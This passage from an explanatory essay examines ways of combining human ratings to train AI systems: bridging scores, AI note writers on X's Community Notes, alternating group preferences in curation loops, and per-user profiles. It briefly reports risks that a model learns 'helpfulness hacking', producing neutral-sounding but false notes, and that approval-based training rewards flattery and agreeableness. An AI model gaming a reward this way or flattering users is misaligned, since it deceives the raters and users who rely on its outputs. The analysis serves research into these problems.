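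Suppose 90 enthusiasts and 10 casual users rate a chatbot's answers, and each group is half left-wing and half right-wing. If the axis is political, each side contains 45 enthusiasts and 5 casual users. An answer full of technical jargon that every enthusiast likes and every casual user dislikes gets 90% approval on each side. Its bridging score is about 0.40, the same as its plain average minus μ. The algorithm treats the answer as a point of agreement between left and right, and the casual users have no more influence than they would under a plain average.

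On a site for rating AI answers or images, the main axis might separate enthusiasts from casual users, realism from fantasy, or long answers from short ones, depending on who the raters are. If casual users are so few that their disagreements with enthusiasts explain little of the variation in ratings, the axis will probably represent a dispute among enthusiasts.

Bridging also doesn't correct faults that both sides like. If left-wing and right-wing users enjoy flattery equally, a flattering answer gets a high score. The method addresses the dominance of one faction, which is a form of selection bias, but not the problem of training on approval. It also doesn't limit how much each member rates, so a few very active members could still capture the results. In simulations by Nudo and colleagues, removing a small fraction of highly active raters changed which notes appeared, despite bridging.

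### Training a model on bridged ratings

Li, De and colleagues proposed using Community Notes ratings to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their reward model would predict how different types of rater would rate a note, then combine the predictions into an expected i_note. Training would make the language model more likely to write notes with a high expected i_note.

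They warned that a model might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or might settle on a single bland style that nobody objects to. To prevent the blandness, they suggested an extra reward for novel notes.

For an image generator, blandness could be the more serious risk. Abstract pictures already do badly under averaging because people are divided about them. If the two camps were fans and non-fans of abstract art, a picture that one camp loved and the other disliked would score near zero under bridging, however many fans it had. Bridging would therefore reduce intensification by a dominant group but could narrow the range of styles further.

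The paper set out a plan but didn't train a model. By June 2026, the team that runs Community Notes had gone some way toward training one. Miller and colleagues describe an automated writer that uses two versions of the language model Grok. One has detailed instructions, and the other, CN Grok, received extra training on what people had previously found helpful. They don't describe that training as reinforcement learning from community feedback, so it may differ from the original proposal.

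AI writers produced 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In four weeks of June 2026, this one AI writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those rated helpful enough to display. Its notes received 22% of members' ratings, and 29% of those ratings went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17% for the best human writers.

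These figures describe the whole system, which also predicts which posts are worth a note, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes that start badly, so they can't show how much the training on ratings contributed. The system may also be creating a curation loop. If X trains the next version on displayed notes, about half of the training examples could come from the previous version.

Li and Bakker provide evidence that a model can appeal to opposing sides without such training. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they ran an AI writer that relied on web searches, instructions and quality checks. Members gave 108,169 ratings to its 1,614 notes and to 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a 100-point scale, neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher than the human notes. Left-leaning raters favored the AI notes by nearly as much, but right-leaning raters favored them by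 only about one point. The advantage shrank toward both political extremes.

X nevertheless displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm pulls scores toward zero when a note has few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

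*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its training involves no bridging. The training signal is how often scientists cite a paper, so a large field could dominate it just as enthusiasts dominate a vote.

### Taking turns during retraining

Bridging selects outputs that both groups like. Another approach has the groups take turns choosing their own favourites, so that the model keeps producing both kinds of output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach in a curation loop without reference data. In such a loop, a single set of preferences eventually leaves only one kind of output.

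In each round, the model generates a batch of candidates. With probability q, the developer keeps one according to the first group's preferences, and otherwise according to the second group's. After many such choices, the developer retrains the model on the kept candidates. The developer can set q to match the size of the groups or to give a small group more influence.

Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model keeps making both groups' favourites, in proportions close to q and 1 − q. They also show that this outcome is a weighted Nash bargain, a standard definition of a fair compromise between parties of unequal power. The proof assumes that

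- the groups' favourites don't overlap, and the model can make both at the start;
- each group's preferences do little to promote the other group's favourites;
- everything else loses ground in every round;
- there are very many candidates to choose from, and retraining reproduces the winners perfectly.

The second condition becomes stricter as the groups become less equal in size. Suppose each group's preferences promote the other's favourites a tenth as strongly as its own. With a 70:30 split, the proof guarantees that the larger group's long-run share stays between 67% and 78%. With a 90:10 split, it no longer guarantees that the smaller group's favourites survive.

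The number of candidates also matters a great deal. Suppose fans of dramatic pictures always pick a dramatic one if they can, and fans of plain pictures always pick a plain one. If p is the present share of dramatic pictures and each person chooses from K pictures,

new share = q × [1 − (1 − p)^K] + (1 − q) × p^K

The first part covers fans of dramatic pictures, who get one unless all K pictures are plain. The second covers fans of plain pictures, who have to accept a dramatic one only if all K are dramatic. The table shows the result for a model that starts out producing equal numbers of dramatic and plain pictures.

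| Pictures to choose from | Long-run share of plain pictures if plain fans make 40% of picks | If they make 10% of picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 32% | 0% |
| 20 | 40% | 8% |
| Very many | 40% | 10% |

When raters choose between two pictures, and 60% always pick dramatic ones while 40% always pick plain ones, the model drifts toward dramatic pictures exactly as it did in the earlier curation loop, where people picked the dramatic picture from 60% of mixed pairs. As plain pictures become rare, the raters who prefer them seldom see one to pick. When raters choose from four pictures, a minority's style survives only if the minority makes more than a quarter of the picks. A developer who used pairs could prevent the drift by giving each group half the picks, whatever its size.

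Falahati and colleagues' tests also show how fragile variety can be. They ran 25 rounds of Ferbach and colleagues' test with ten classes of small pictures. With one favourite class, that class again took over. With two favourites and equal turns, the generator's output was about as varied as if it made three classes equally often. When the turns were split 70:30, the generator again made almost nothing but one class, although a 70:30 mix would have lasted under the theory's ideal conditions.

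In another test, the researchers used three existing programs that predict how much people will like a picture, including LAION's aesthetic predictor. Using all three in turn gave better and more varied pictures than using one or two. But when they left out the LAION predictor, the pictures' LAION scores became about as uniform as when a single program made all the choices. Taking turns thus preserves variety in the qualities that at least one rater judges, but may reduce it in others.

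The method mainly addresses drift caused by retraining. It can also correct selection bias between known groups if the developer sets q to match their shares of the target population. This requires knowing which group each rater belongs to and what the missing groups want. When the groups' tastes are similar, the model converges on a compromise instead of keeping both styles, as in a simulation by Falahati and colleagues.

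### A model for each user

Personalization removes the need to combine everyone's votes into one result. Midjourney lets people rate pictures to build a profile that adjusts the generator toward their own taste. If 60% of users want dramatic light and 40% want ordinary light, any single default disappoints a large group. Accurate profiles could satisfy both groups, and a fan who rated 2,000 pictures a day would not directly affect anyone else's profile.

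Giving each user a separate profile is the most complete remedy for one group imposing its taste on another, if each profile uses only its owner's ratings. But one person supplies few ratings. If someone prefers dramatic pictures 60% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that most of their first ten choices will be plain. A company can improve early guesses by using ratings from people with similar tastes, but this restores some of the crowd's influence.

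Personal profiles also remove the restraint that other people's tastes provide. A user who keeps picking the more dramatic picture may get ever more dramatic ones, because the choices of people who prefer plain pictures don't affect that user's profile. This may be harmless in an image generator, since the user is the one who has to like the picture, but a chatbot could become more agreeable to people who enjoy agreement. Profiles already made most models more agreeable in the tests described earlier. Bridging keeps some restraint because it requires approval from someone who usually disagrees.

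People who never rate get the least from all three methods. Bridging can give ten dissenters as much weight as ninety enthusiasts, but it can't count dissenters who don't rate. X has introduced a check that compares some notes' scores with those from randomly sampled raters. This helps correct for people choosing which notes to rate, but if the sample comes only from members, it leaves out people who never joined. Taking turns leaves out any group whose wishes nobody has recorded. A personalized generator has to use its default style for people who never rate, and depends on it heavily for those who rate little, even if the company tuned that default on enthusiasts' ratings.
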